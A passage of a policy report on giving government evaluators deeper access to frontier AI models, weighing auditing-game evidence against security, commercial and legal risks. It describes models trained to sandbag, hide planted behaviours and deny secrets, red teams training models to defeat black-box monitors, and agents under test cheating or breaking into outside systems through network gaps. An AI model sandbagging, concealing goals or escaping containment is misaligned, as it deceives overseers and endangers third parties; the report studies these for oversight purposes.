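Access to training led the blue team to change its mind about Cedar, because fine-tuning the model on a single correct answer to a test raised its score above the level it reached with the password. The same method would probably have exposed Oak, but the blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on those tasks rose by 35 percentage points. Training the models not to refuse revealed no hidden ability in either sandbagger.

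But training also improved some harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training is better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it, and recommend that developers use it for removal.

It is hard to draw conclusions about access from this game. The same people audited the same models in both phases, so they had already spent 160 person-hours on them before the second phase began. No team was limited to queries. The rules also favoured methods that use a model's internals, because the red team was allowed to train its models to defeat black-box monitors but not white-box ones, a restriction that a malicious developer would not face.

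Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method would succeed. After the game, they tried more methods, including sparse autoencoders and adding random noise to the activations, and some showed promise. They don't count this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won, because by then they knew which models were sandbagging, which makes it much easier to choose settings that give the right answer.

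### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, a much larger study, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Between them, the models had 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour by training a model either on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

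The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives results across all 56 models.

| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's message, or having it continue raw text (tested separately) | 34.5–35.0% |
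| The same three tools, with a second AI model generating many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and they used kinds of access that had made no difference when the agent had to think up its own inputs. For example, the agent never had the model continue raw text in two-thirds of the audits where it could. In this study, good software for generating inputs helped more than access to the model's internals.

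Tools that used a model's internals helped with some models. When researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker training against confessing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points.

An ideal auditor could ignore an unhelpful tool, so a tool that lowers the success rate must be distracting the agent. Steering towards honesty, for instance, often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. At other times the agent had useful evidence but failed to use it. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

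One planted behaviour was scepticism towards laws regulating AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations, and 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but having the model write the user's messages did, because it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

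*AuditBench* comes closer than the human games to varying only the auditor's access, but it tests a narrow kind of deep access. Three of the white-box tools used activations from 50 generic prompts chosen by the researchers, so the agent couldn't see the activations for its own questions. It also couldn't fine-tune the models or read their training data. The agent wasn't penalized for wrong guesses, and none of the 56 models was harmless, so the study doesn't show which tools would cause the most false alarms.

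### Getting models to reveal secrets

Black-box methods also did best in an earlier study by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The researchers trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one gave advice that assumed the user was a particular gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess the secret.

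The best method was to write the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's message worked similarly. With these methods, the auditor found the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Tools that read the activations helped less with those two secrets. A model asked for its secret can refuse without drawing on it, which leaves little in the activations for a tool to read.

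None of the methods worked well on the secret word at first. Training had strongly suppressed the word in English, and results improved when the researchers asked for it in another language. This was another case where a better query helped without deeper access.

Cywiński and colleagues' definition of "black-box" access includes some things that a standard interface doesn't offer, such as letting the model continue a half-written user message. The best tools in *AuditBench* depended on similar permissions, so these results don't show that ordinary customer access is enough. A government evaluator would have to request these permissions specifically, although they reveal no more about the weights than ordinary outputs do.

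### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All these games use flaws that researchers planted, and such flaws may be unusually easy to see in a model's activations. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in the activations even when the model is doing something else. An auditor can then search the activations for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation.

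In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kinds of tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. They ran open models on real user conversations, picked out unexpected behaviour and changed the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 answers because two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 answers.

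The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some tests it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for predictor models from three companies, even after the researchers had tried hard to get better results from the tools. Some of the researchers had helped develop two of the three tools, so they are unlikely to have set out to make the tools look bad.

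The tools usually detected the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but seldom the link between them. For changes that affected the behaviour, the tool that describes activations in sentences included a cause in its description only 0.6% of the time. A natural mistake like Gemma's also leaves no out-of-place concept to find, because its cause is already in the prompt.

Access to internals may still help auditors with natural flaws. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering. They also studied behaviour that an auditor can explain by editing prompts, at a cost of about $1–2 per investigation. Internals may matter more where editing prompts can't test an explanation, for example when a model processes a prompt as a possible evaluation but doesn't mention this in its output. Karvonen and colleagues regard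 their result as evidence against internals helping in these harder cases too, but they didn't test them directly.

In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it. A real model that decided to sandbag might say so in its chain of thought. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

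How researchers plant a flaw can also determine which tools appear to work. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model on a small dataset with no unrelated text. This biased its activations towards the secret and made the white-box tools look unrealistically effective. They later added ten times as many unrelated conversations to prevent this. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted gender and race biases in models for clinical tasks and found that black-box audits succeeded more often when a model put its bias into words (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). It is therefore risky to generalise from a game that plants flaws in only one way.

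### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Access | Task | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Varied between teams | Find a hidden objective | Three of four human teams succeeded | Too few teams to separate access from skill and luck |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Queries; activations | Guess a secret | Queries over 90% in two of three settings; activations helped less | Small AI auditor; simple secrets |
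| Taylor and colleagues | Weights without training; then with training | Find sandbaggers | One of five models right, then two of five | Same team and models in both phases |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat; special sampling; activations | Find one of 14 behaviours | Best black-box tool 58.0%; chat alone 35.5%; internals helped on some models | The agent used many tools badly |
| Lamerton and Roger | Queries; training data | Find a secret loyalty | Queries found nothing without the politician's name; data gave leads | Poisoned text was blatant and common |
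| Anthropic's game, as Dubach reports it | Activations; training data | Find a hidden motivation | 12–15% with activations; keyword search of the data took seconds | The flaw may have left obvious text in the data |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Conversation alone; conversation and activations | Predict the effect of editing a prompt | No gain from activations | Reading only; easily tested behaviour |

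### Is deeper access necessary?

Deeper access permits more tests, which is clear without an auditing game because an auditor who can only chat with a model can't fine-tune it. New tests that need deeper access are still appearing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) brings out hidden behaviour by training a model on a small, fixed set of examples, and the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour. The paper does not show that this method works better than other auditing methods.

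There is also reasonable evidence that auditors with deeper access have found more in some settings. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar after transcripts and prompts had failed, and training data gave auditors leads to a loyalty that queries missed. The evidence is strongest for access to fine-tuning and training data, and weaker for tools that only read activations, which often did worse than good queries.

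The games do not show that deeper access is necessary in general. Auditors found many of the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* using queries, and in an Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found seven of ten by holding hundreds of conversations at once. To show that queries are not enough, an experiment would need a flaw that skilled auditors repeatedly miss with generous query access and repeatedly find with deeper access. Cedar comes closest, but it is one model, audited by one team, and the red team built it to defeat black-box tests.

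The case for deeper access therefore depends on how likely it is that someone, or the model itself, is hiding the flaw. Many varied queries may well find a bad habit that the developer overlooked. But if a model has learned to imitate a weaker one, more queries of the same kind may only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer, as happened with Cedar.

A government body could test how access affects auditing more directly than anyone has so far. AISI and *AuditBench* have both released their models, so it could randomly assign auditors to work with ordinary chat, special sampling, activations, fine-tuning or training data. It would need to add harmless models to the *AuditBench* set and penalise false alarms. It would also need models with accidental flaws, where researchers had confirmed the cause of each flaw by retraining the model without that cause.

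## Security risks of giving evaluators deeper access

Fine-tuning and training data helped auditors most in these experiments, but security specialists rate them among the more dangerous kinds of access to grant. Hurel and colleagues describe an impasse in which developers restrict access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need.

### Why another copy worries developers

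Every extra person, account or machine with access to a frontier model gives a thief another way to steal it, and a developer can't reverse the theft of its weights. The developer can cancel a stolen password or fix a faulty filter, but anyone who has copied the weights can run them without filters or monitoring and pass them on. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

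The risk also grows with the number of places that hold a copy. If p1 to pk are the chances that thieves succeed at each of k organisations in a year, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pk).

Suppose the chance of theft is 2% at the developer and 2% at each of three governments that hold copies. The chance of at least one theft is then 7.8%. If only one government holds a copy but poor security raises its chance of theft to 10%, the overall chance is 11.8%, and most of that comes from the government's copy. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a developer with good security might worry about an evaluator with worse security.

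### Ways to steal the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. The table shows how RAND's nine categories of attack could apply to an outside evaluator.

| Category of attack | How it could involve an evaluator |
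|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | An attacker exploits out-of-date software on the evaluator's computer |
| Compromising credentials | An attacker tricks the evaluator into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | An attacker finds a flaw in the login system for evaluators |
| Bypassing the main security system | The evaluator keeps a second copy with weaker protection |
| Attacks specific to AI | Someone uses the evaluator's account to train an imitation of the model |
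| Reaching isolated data or networks | An attacker taps the evaluator's connection |
| Physical access | A thief takes a laptop from the evaluator's hotel room |
| Supply chain attacks | An attacker breaks into a company that supplies the evaluator's software |
| Human intelligence | A foreign agency bribes, threatens or plants a member of staff |

Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. For example, encryption won't stop an authorised person from misusing access, and excellent security at the developer won't protect a copy held elsewhere. RAND's experts disagreed about how often states could carry out the most advanced attacks, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

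### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keeping weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
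| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; eight independent layers |

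RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) doesn't address insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Evaluators with legitimate access to the weights are insiders, whether they work for the developer or a government, so a system that gives them this access needs at least SL3.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres. This gives developers a target, but doesn't show that any of them has met it.

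The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a company could not secure its weights unless it reduced that number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that restricted interfaces could ease this conflict by letting people work with a model without being able to copy it.

They also disagreed about limits on how much data can leave the system. At ten kilobytes per second, copying the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take more than six years. That is fast enough for an evaluator to read a model's answers but far too slow to export activations in bulk, so evaluators would have to analyse the activations on the developer's machines.

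### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft of weights. The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues covers seven categories of risk:

- model theft, including training an imitation on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor or removing safety controls
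- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- credential compromise, such as a stolen password
- access persistence, in which access continues after it should have ended.

They add weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. They then rate, in a matrix, how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

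| Access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Jailbreaks | Theft; weaponisation; credentials; persistence | Reconstruction; exposure |
| Reading internals | Theft; exposure | Reconstruction; jailbreaks; weaponisation; credentials | None |
| Changing internals | Manipulation; jailbreaks; weaponisation; persistence | Theft; exposure; credentials | None |
| System settings | None | Jailbreaks; exposure; credentials; persistence | Manipulation |
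| Training data | Reconstruction; exposure | Manipulation; weaponisation; credentials | Jailbreaks |
| Evaluation data and results | Exposure | Reconstruction; jailbreaks; credentials | Manipulation; weaponisation |
| Tools and test environment | Persistence | Jailbreaks | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Credentials; persistence | Theft; manipulation; weaponisation; exposure | Reconstruction; jailbreaks |

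Permission to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, has the most high risk ratings. Hurel and colleagues conclude that risk varies by degree, with no clean division between safe black-box access and dangerous white-box access. Queries alone can help someone imitate a model or find a jailbreak. Combining different kinds of access can also increase the danger. For example, someone who reads a report on a model's weak points can exploit them through an ordinary customer account.

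The ratings don't measure how much damage an attack would do. Queries rate high for jailbreaks and reading internals rates high for theft, but a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and its effect ends with the session, while theft of a model can't be undone. The row for reading internals also combines activations with weights, so a request for activations from one layer would get the same high theft rating as a request for all the weights, even though the activations reveal far less. Some numbers still reveal more than they seem to. For example, researchers used logits to recover a model's final layer.

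The high rating for manipulation also depends on which copy the evaluator can change. An evaluator who plants a backdoor in a separate test copy can't harm customers unless the developer later deploys that copy. Deleting the copy after the test would remove most of this risk.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and describe the ratings as indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples are unrelated to evaluations. Google, whose models outsiders might inspect, supported the project. That doesn't seem to have biased the report against outside testing, since Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. The report leaves out government regulators, so it doesn't assess the protections or dangers specific to a state.

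### A copied model: the LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of a model shared with outside researchers is that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. According to CyberScoop, Meta had offered the weights to selected researchers and said it would approve access case by case. The following month, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly online. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

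The RUSI report classifies the leak of Meta's model weights as accidental exposure and blames human and technical errors as well as inadequate protection. Meta didn't mean to release the model publicly, but the leak was not purely an accident, because a 4chan member uploaded it. The leak also shows the limits of vetting, since once approved researchers could download the weights, Meta had no technical means of stopping them, or anyone who obtained a researcher's copy, from sharing them.

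The case is strong evidence against sending weights to many people, but much weaker evidence against giving access to a few supervised inspectors. Meta said the release was aimed at "further democratizing access" to AI research, which is a different aim from that of a confidential safety audit. An inspector who uses the weights on the developer's servers, through an interface that prevents copying, has far less opportunity to leak them than someone who is sent a copy.

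### Leaked know-how

Such an interface does less to protect what evaluators learn about how a developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on securing model weights to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to obtain this knowledge and defines five levels of protection. Some ideas fit in a few lines of code, and someone could pass them on in a short conversation or learn them by glancing at a screen.

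Know-how is harder to protect than weights, although RAND considers the problem manageable. A limit on outgoing data can stop an evaluator from copying two terabytes of weights, but not from remembering that a certain reward worked well. Employees can steal know-how too. In 2025 the US Justice Department charged a former Google employee with economic espionage, accusing him of taking information about the company's systems for training AI.

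The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people see a complete method. This can conflict with an audit. To find out why a model learned to cheat, an investigator may need to compare the training data, the reward code and the checkpoints, which a company with strict compartments would keep apart. Several investigators could each examine one part and share only their findings, but they might miss a cause that is clear only to someone who sees all the parts together.

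A developer can disclose only the training methods relevant to an evaluator's question, even when it gives the evaluator broad permission to query or fine-tune the model. An evaluator testing whether a helpful-only model can assist with a biological weapon may need to know very little about how the developer trained it, while one checking a claim about filtered data will need to know a good deal more.

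### Leaked weaknesses

An attacker could use a jailbreak that an evaluator finds. The matrix lists the spread of such jailbreaks as a risk of query access, and warns that evaluation results can reveal a model's known vulnerabilities and defences. A list of successful prompts may fit on one page, so it is as easy to leak as know-how.

The damage from a discovered weakness is usually easier to limit than the damage from stolen weights. If the developer still controls the model, it can block the prompts that exploit the weakness, retrain the model or suspend the service. The danger is therefore greatest between the discovery of a weakness and its repair. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreements on how evaluators should disclose vulnerabilities, including a deadline, set in hours, for telling the developer about dangerous capabilities.

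A general method for finding jailbreaks may still work after the developer has blocked every prompt it produced, and it may also work on other companies' models. AISI has an automated technique of this kind, so it needs to protect the technique as well as the prompts it generates. A government might also be tempted to keep a weakness secret for its intelligence agencies to use, which would leave the developer's customers exposed for longer. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the evaluator to report every vulnerability to the developer.

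### Damage by a model under test

A model can also cause harm during a test without anyone stealing or leaking anything, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Such incidents also put outsiders who never agreed to take part at risk.

A government's own tests carry the same risk. In AISI's tests, Astra's supply-chain attacks hit only simulated targets, but a similar lapse in the network or the instructions could expose real targets to attack.

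Several things can combine to cause such an incident. Evaluators switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, and they give it tools for attacking computers. The task may reward any route to success, including one the designers didn't intend. The isolation may have an unnoticed gap. The cheating that AISI reported in July 2026 shows that evaluators can't assume a model will stay within the intended task.

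One expert told RAND that even classified networks meant to have no connection to the internet had about 300 unintended communications a year. A person might never notice a brief connection, but an AI agent searching for a way out could find and use it.

This risk depends mainly on the model's abilities, its tools and the network around it. Giving an agent hacking tools and an internet connection creates considerable danger even if the evaluator has only black-box access, while reading a model's activations as it answers questions creates little. The RUSI report mentions model misbehaviour but concentrates on human attackers and human error, so its matrix has no column for this risk. Passwords, vetting and confidentiality agreements wouldn't prevent such misbehaviour. The evaluator needs a network that blocks real targets by default, clear limits in the instructions, and a person or automated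 system that watches the run and can stop it.

### Could auditors be as trustworthy as employees?

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors could pose about the same risk of leaks as a developer's own employees. They point to financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under strict contracts and shared professional standards. The law also requires those auditors to avoid conflicts of interest. Employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

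Comparing auditors with employees is reasonable, but the strength of the comparison depends on how many employees already have access. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. At a company where 500 employees have access, the chance of at least one leak is 4.9%, and adding ten equally reliable auditors raises it to 5.0%. At a company that has reduced the number to 20, the same ten auditors raise the chance from 0.2% to 0.3%, an increase of half. The company with better security therefore has more reason to object to adding auditors, although its total risk remains much lower.

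Casper and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether, without outside laws to support them, developers could get auditors to follow security rules as reliably as employees do. A company can dismiss an employee, who may also own shares in it, but its main hold over an outside auditor is usually a contract. Even if auditors were as reliable as employees, that would not prove the risk acceptable, because RAND's experts took the danger from insiders seriously.

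### Would a government be safer?

A government can provide some of the outside enforcement that private auditors lack. It can require security clearances, investigate staff and prosecute people who leak classified information. Its security agencies have experience with foreign spies, which RAND considers necessary at SL4. RAND equates part of SL5 with the protection the US requires for its most sensitive intelligence. A government evaluator with access to facilities that meet this standard might protect a model better than its developer does.

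A security clearance shows only that investigators found no sufficient reason to refuse it. RAND's examples of spies who held clearances include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen. RAND also lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In one such breach, WikiLeaks said it had obtained a collection of the CIA's hacking tools. A similar breach at an AI evaluator could release jailbreaks for several companies' models at once.

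The security clearance system has itself been a target. Attackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US Office of Personnel Management and reach tens of millions of records from security clearance applications. Foreign intelligence agencies often begin by looking for people with access whom they can pressure or persuade, and these records could help them choose targets. The breach also shows why an evaluator's contractors need protection as strong as the evaluator's own.

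A government that tests every leading model could also end up holding the secrets of several competitors. A single break-in might expose all of them, which would make the evaluator a more attractive target. RAND's security levels depend partly on how much effort an attacker will make, so the combined material could need SL5 if it became a top priority for a foreign state, even if SL4 would have been enough for each company's material on its own.

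The simplest way to reduce this danger is not to build the collection. The evaluator can leave the weights with the developers, delete sensitive material after each test and assign separate teams to rival companies. Separate teams would also be less likely to reveal one company's methods while questioning another. But a team that knows only one company's models may not recognise a problem that another team has already found. The teams could share descriptions of flaws and test methods while keeping weights, training code and company documents separate.

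## Commercial and legal objections

Developers would have reasons to limit government access even if nobody stole or leaked anything. A review can delay a release and take up the time of scarce staff. It can also inadvertently reveal ideas to a competitor, produce findings that damage the company, and leave the government with documents that others can request.

### What companies have told lawmakers

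Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code. This is partly right, because the code that runs a neural network reveals little about how a trained model behaves, which depends mostly on the weights. But "always" is too strong, since queries can't show whether a developer applied the data filter it advertised.

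In a submission on the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms rather than AI models, Google also objected to letting third parties require direct access to platforms' algorithms. It warned that such access could help bad actors game the systems and could expose commercially sensitive information or users' private data. These concerns are about who receives the information, so confidentiality rules can at least partly address them.

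Other businesses objected to the AI Act itself. ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), published by a Polish employers' association, called the draft requirement to reveal source code to market surveillance authorities disproportionate as worded. *Article 74* of the final Act lets these authorities see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted testing and document checks or found them insufficient. Lobbying continued, and *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, has a section headed "Remove source code access provisions".

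Testing a model before asking for its code is sensible when tests are likely to reveal the problem. It works less well for a hidden flaw, because an authority may see clean results and have no grounds to ask for the code.

### Delay and staff time

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, far more than evaluators often get. Charnock and colleagues accept that longer reviews may delay releases. They add that a model can change a great deal over 20 business days, so evaluators may test a different version from the one the company releases.

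A review need not add four weeks to the schedule if it runs alongside the developer's own tests. Evaluators could do most of their work on a late version of the model and repeat a short set of tests on the final one. This approach has been partly tried, since developers already give outsiders access to pre-release versions, though usually for much less than 20 days. If the final version gives different results, the developer still has to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model with an incomplete review.

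Staff time is harder to save, because somebody has to set up accounts, explain the code, supervise visits and check what evaluators take away. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may have nobody with experience of the necessary safeguards, or nobody with time to spare. A review that occupied four people for four weeks would take up less than 1% of a year's work at a company of 50, but it may delay the company's most important project if those four run the training of its next model.

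Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to shorten negotiations. A liaison can spare engineers from routine requests, but probably can't explain why a reward formula changed halfway through training. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, whom a single liaison could hardly have replaced.

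### Ideas that travel between rivals

An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass information from one to another. For example, someone who has seen a company prevent cheating with an unusual grader might ask a competitor why it doesn't use one, and the question alone would reveal the idea.

Confidentiality agreements forbid deliberate disclosure but do little to stop evaluators from accidentally revealing one developer's information to another through the questions they ask. Separate teams for each developer would do more, but each team would be small. If AISI divided 100 technical staff equally among five developers, each team would have 20 people, or five each for biology, cybersecurity, safeguards and model behaviour.

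Staff also change jobs. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. A waiting period would stop an evaluator from reading one company's training code and then immediately joining its rival. It would also make evaluators harder to recruit, since people who have trained frontier models are among those best able to examine them.

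Outsiders can handle competitors' secrets routinely, as financial auditors do. In the United States, according to Casper and colleagues, auditors receive formal training in confidentiality and sign contracts with non-disclosure clauses, and each engagement has written terms suited to the client. Registered auditors must follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforce the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on auditor independence.

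The system has failed at times. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Former board employees who had joined KPMG helped obtain the lists. A company's accounts are also less useful to a competitor than a training method, so even a clean record in auditing would not prove that the same rules could protect AI know-how.

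Bank supervision is a closer comparison for a public evaluator because the examiners work for the state. They read confidential records at competing banks, and US law makes certain senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined. But unlike a bank, which can't operate without supervision, an AI developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it.

AI developers have shared unreleased models and some internal documents under contracts with confidentiality terms, but this provides little evidence of how well such terms would protect a complete set of training code. Cooling-off periods, separate teams and liaisons have little track record in AI, so the case for them relies mainly on evidence from other industries.

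### When disclosure to a government takes property

In US law, a trade secret is business information, such as a formula or a compilation of facts, that gives its owner an advantage over competitors who don't know it. Public information doesn't qualify, so a developer couldn't claim ordinary web pages in its training data, though it might claim its selection of pages, its filter rules or the proportions in which it mixed its sources. Training code and reward formulas are easier to claim. An owner who discloses a secret to somebody with no duty to protect it loses the property right, so developers have good reason to insist on confidentiality terms before sharing anything.

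The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The main precedent on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To register its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data that cost more than $23.6 million to produce. Federal pesticide law let the agency publish much of this data and use it when assessing competitors' products.

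The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law recognises as property. Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when the company submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could later publication or use for a competitor be a taking? | Comparable case for training code |
|---|---|---|---|
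| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No | The developer submits code without any promise of secrecy |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation | The government promises in writing to keep the code secret |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with stated exceptions | No, if the agency kept to those exceptions | The law lists what the government may publish or reuse |

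When the law authorises a taking for public use, the owner can normally sue for money but can't get a court order to stop it. Money would do little for a developer whose training method had become public. The ruling also covers more than publication. If an agency promised to use a company's code only to evaluate that company's model and then used it to assess a rival's, the agency might owe compensation even if nobody outside it saw the code.

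In *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts disclosure law before handing anything over. The law required them to list the additives in each brand in order of quantity, and it allowed the state to publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that this "could reduce risks to public health". Two of the three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit found the law unconstitutional.

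Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, considered the economic impact, the companies' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. He concluded that publication would destroy valuable secrets for a speculative benefit. Massachusetts argued that companies could avoid the requirement by not selling there, but he did not think a state could demand trade secrets in return for permission to sell a legal product. Monsanto had received more in exchange, including a period of exclusive use for some of its data.

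The companies objected to the state's power to publish the lists, not to officials reading them. They had already given Texas similar lists without complaint, because Texas law prohibited publishing trade secrets.

A law that made developers submit training code before selling a model, and let officials publish it whenever publication might improve safety, would therefore be open to challenge. A requirement for confidential inspection would be much easier to defend, although neither case decided whether such a demand could itself be a taking. *Reilly* is also a limited precedent, because it binds federal courts only in part of New England and Puerto Rico, not in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and because the judges disagreed about the reasoning. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2004), the lead opinion and the dissent agreed on the three-part test, while the judge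 who gave Torruella his majority used a different approach.

### Requests for government files

The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. Training code and unpublished dataset details would probably be exempt. An evaluator's own conclusions are less likely to be, unless they reveal what the developer supplied. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. But the US Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that this Act does not guarantee confidentiality to companies that submit data.

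State law may protect trade secrets less. At the time of *Reilly*, the Massachusetts public records law protected them only if a company submitted them voluntarily, to help develop public policy, and with a promise of confidentiality. A developer required to hand over its code could therefore have had less protection than one that volunteered it. A state that wanted to demand code could address this by writing an exemption into the same law.

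Banks have stronger legal protection than AI developers for what they share with the government. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for reports on bank examinations. A bank can also give its federal supervisor a legally privileged document, such as its lawyers' advice, without losing the right to withhold it from others. These rules apply only to financial institutions, so a developer that gave an AI evaluator its lawyers' memo about a known flaw might later have to give the memo to people suing the company. Congress could pass similar rules for AI evaluations, but a contract between a developer and an evaluator can't bind a court or outsiders.

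### Confidentiality under the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. It exempts cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing misconduct to protect the public interest.

If the Commission lawfully demands training data or code, Article 78 lets the developer claim confidential treatment but gives it no general right to refuse. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system that sends sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The public gets a summary of the training content, while authorities can get more.

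Companies may still claim too much as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that treating basic facts about how a system works as proprietary can obstruct the Act's transparency duties. Similarly, a 1972 American pesticide law prohibited the EPA from publishing trade secrets without defining them, and companies won several lawsuits by arguing that the term included health and safety data. As a result, the agency could not publish much of the evidence behind its decisions.

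### Damaging findings and the right to report them

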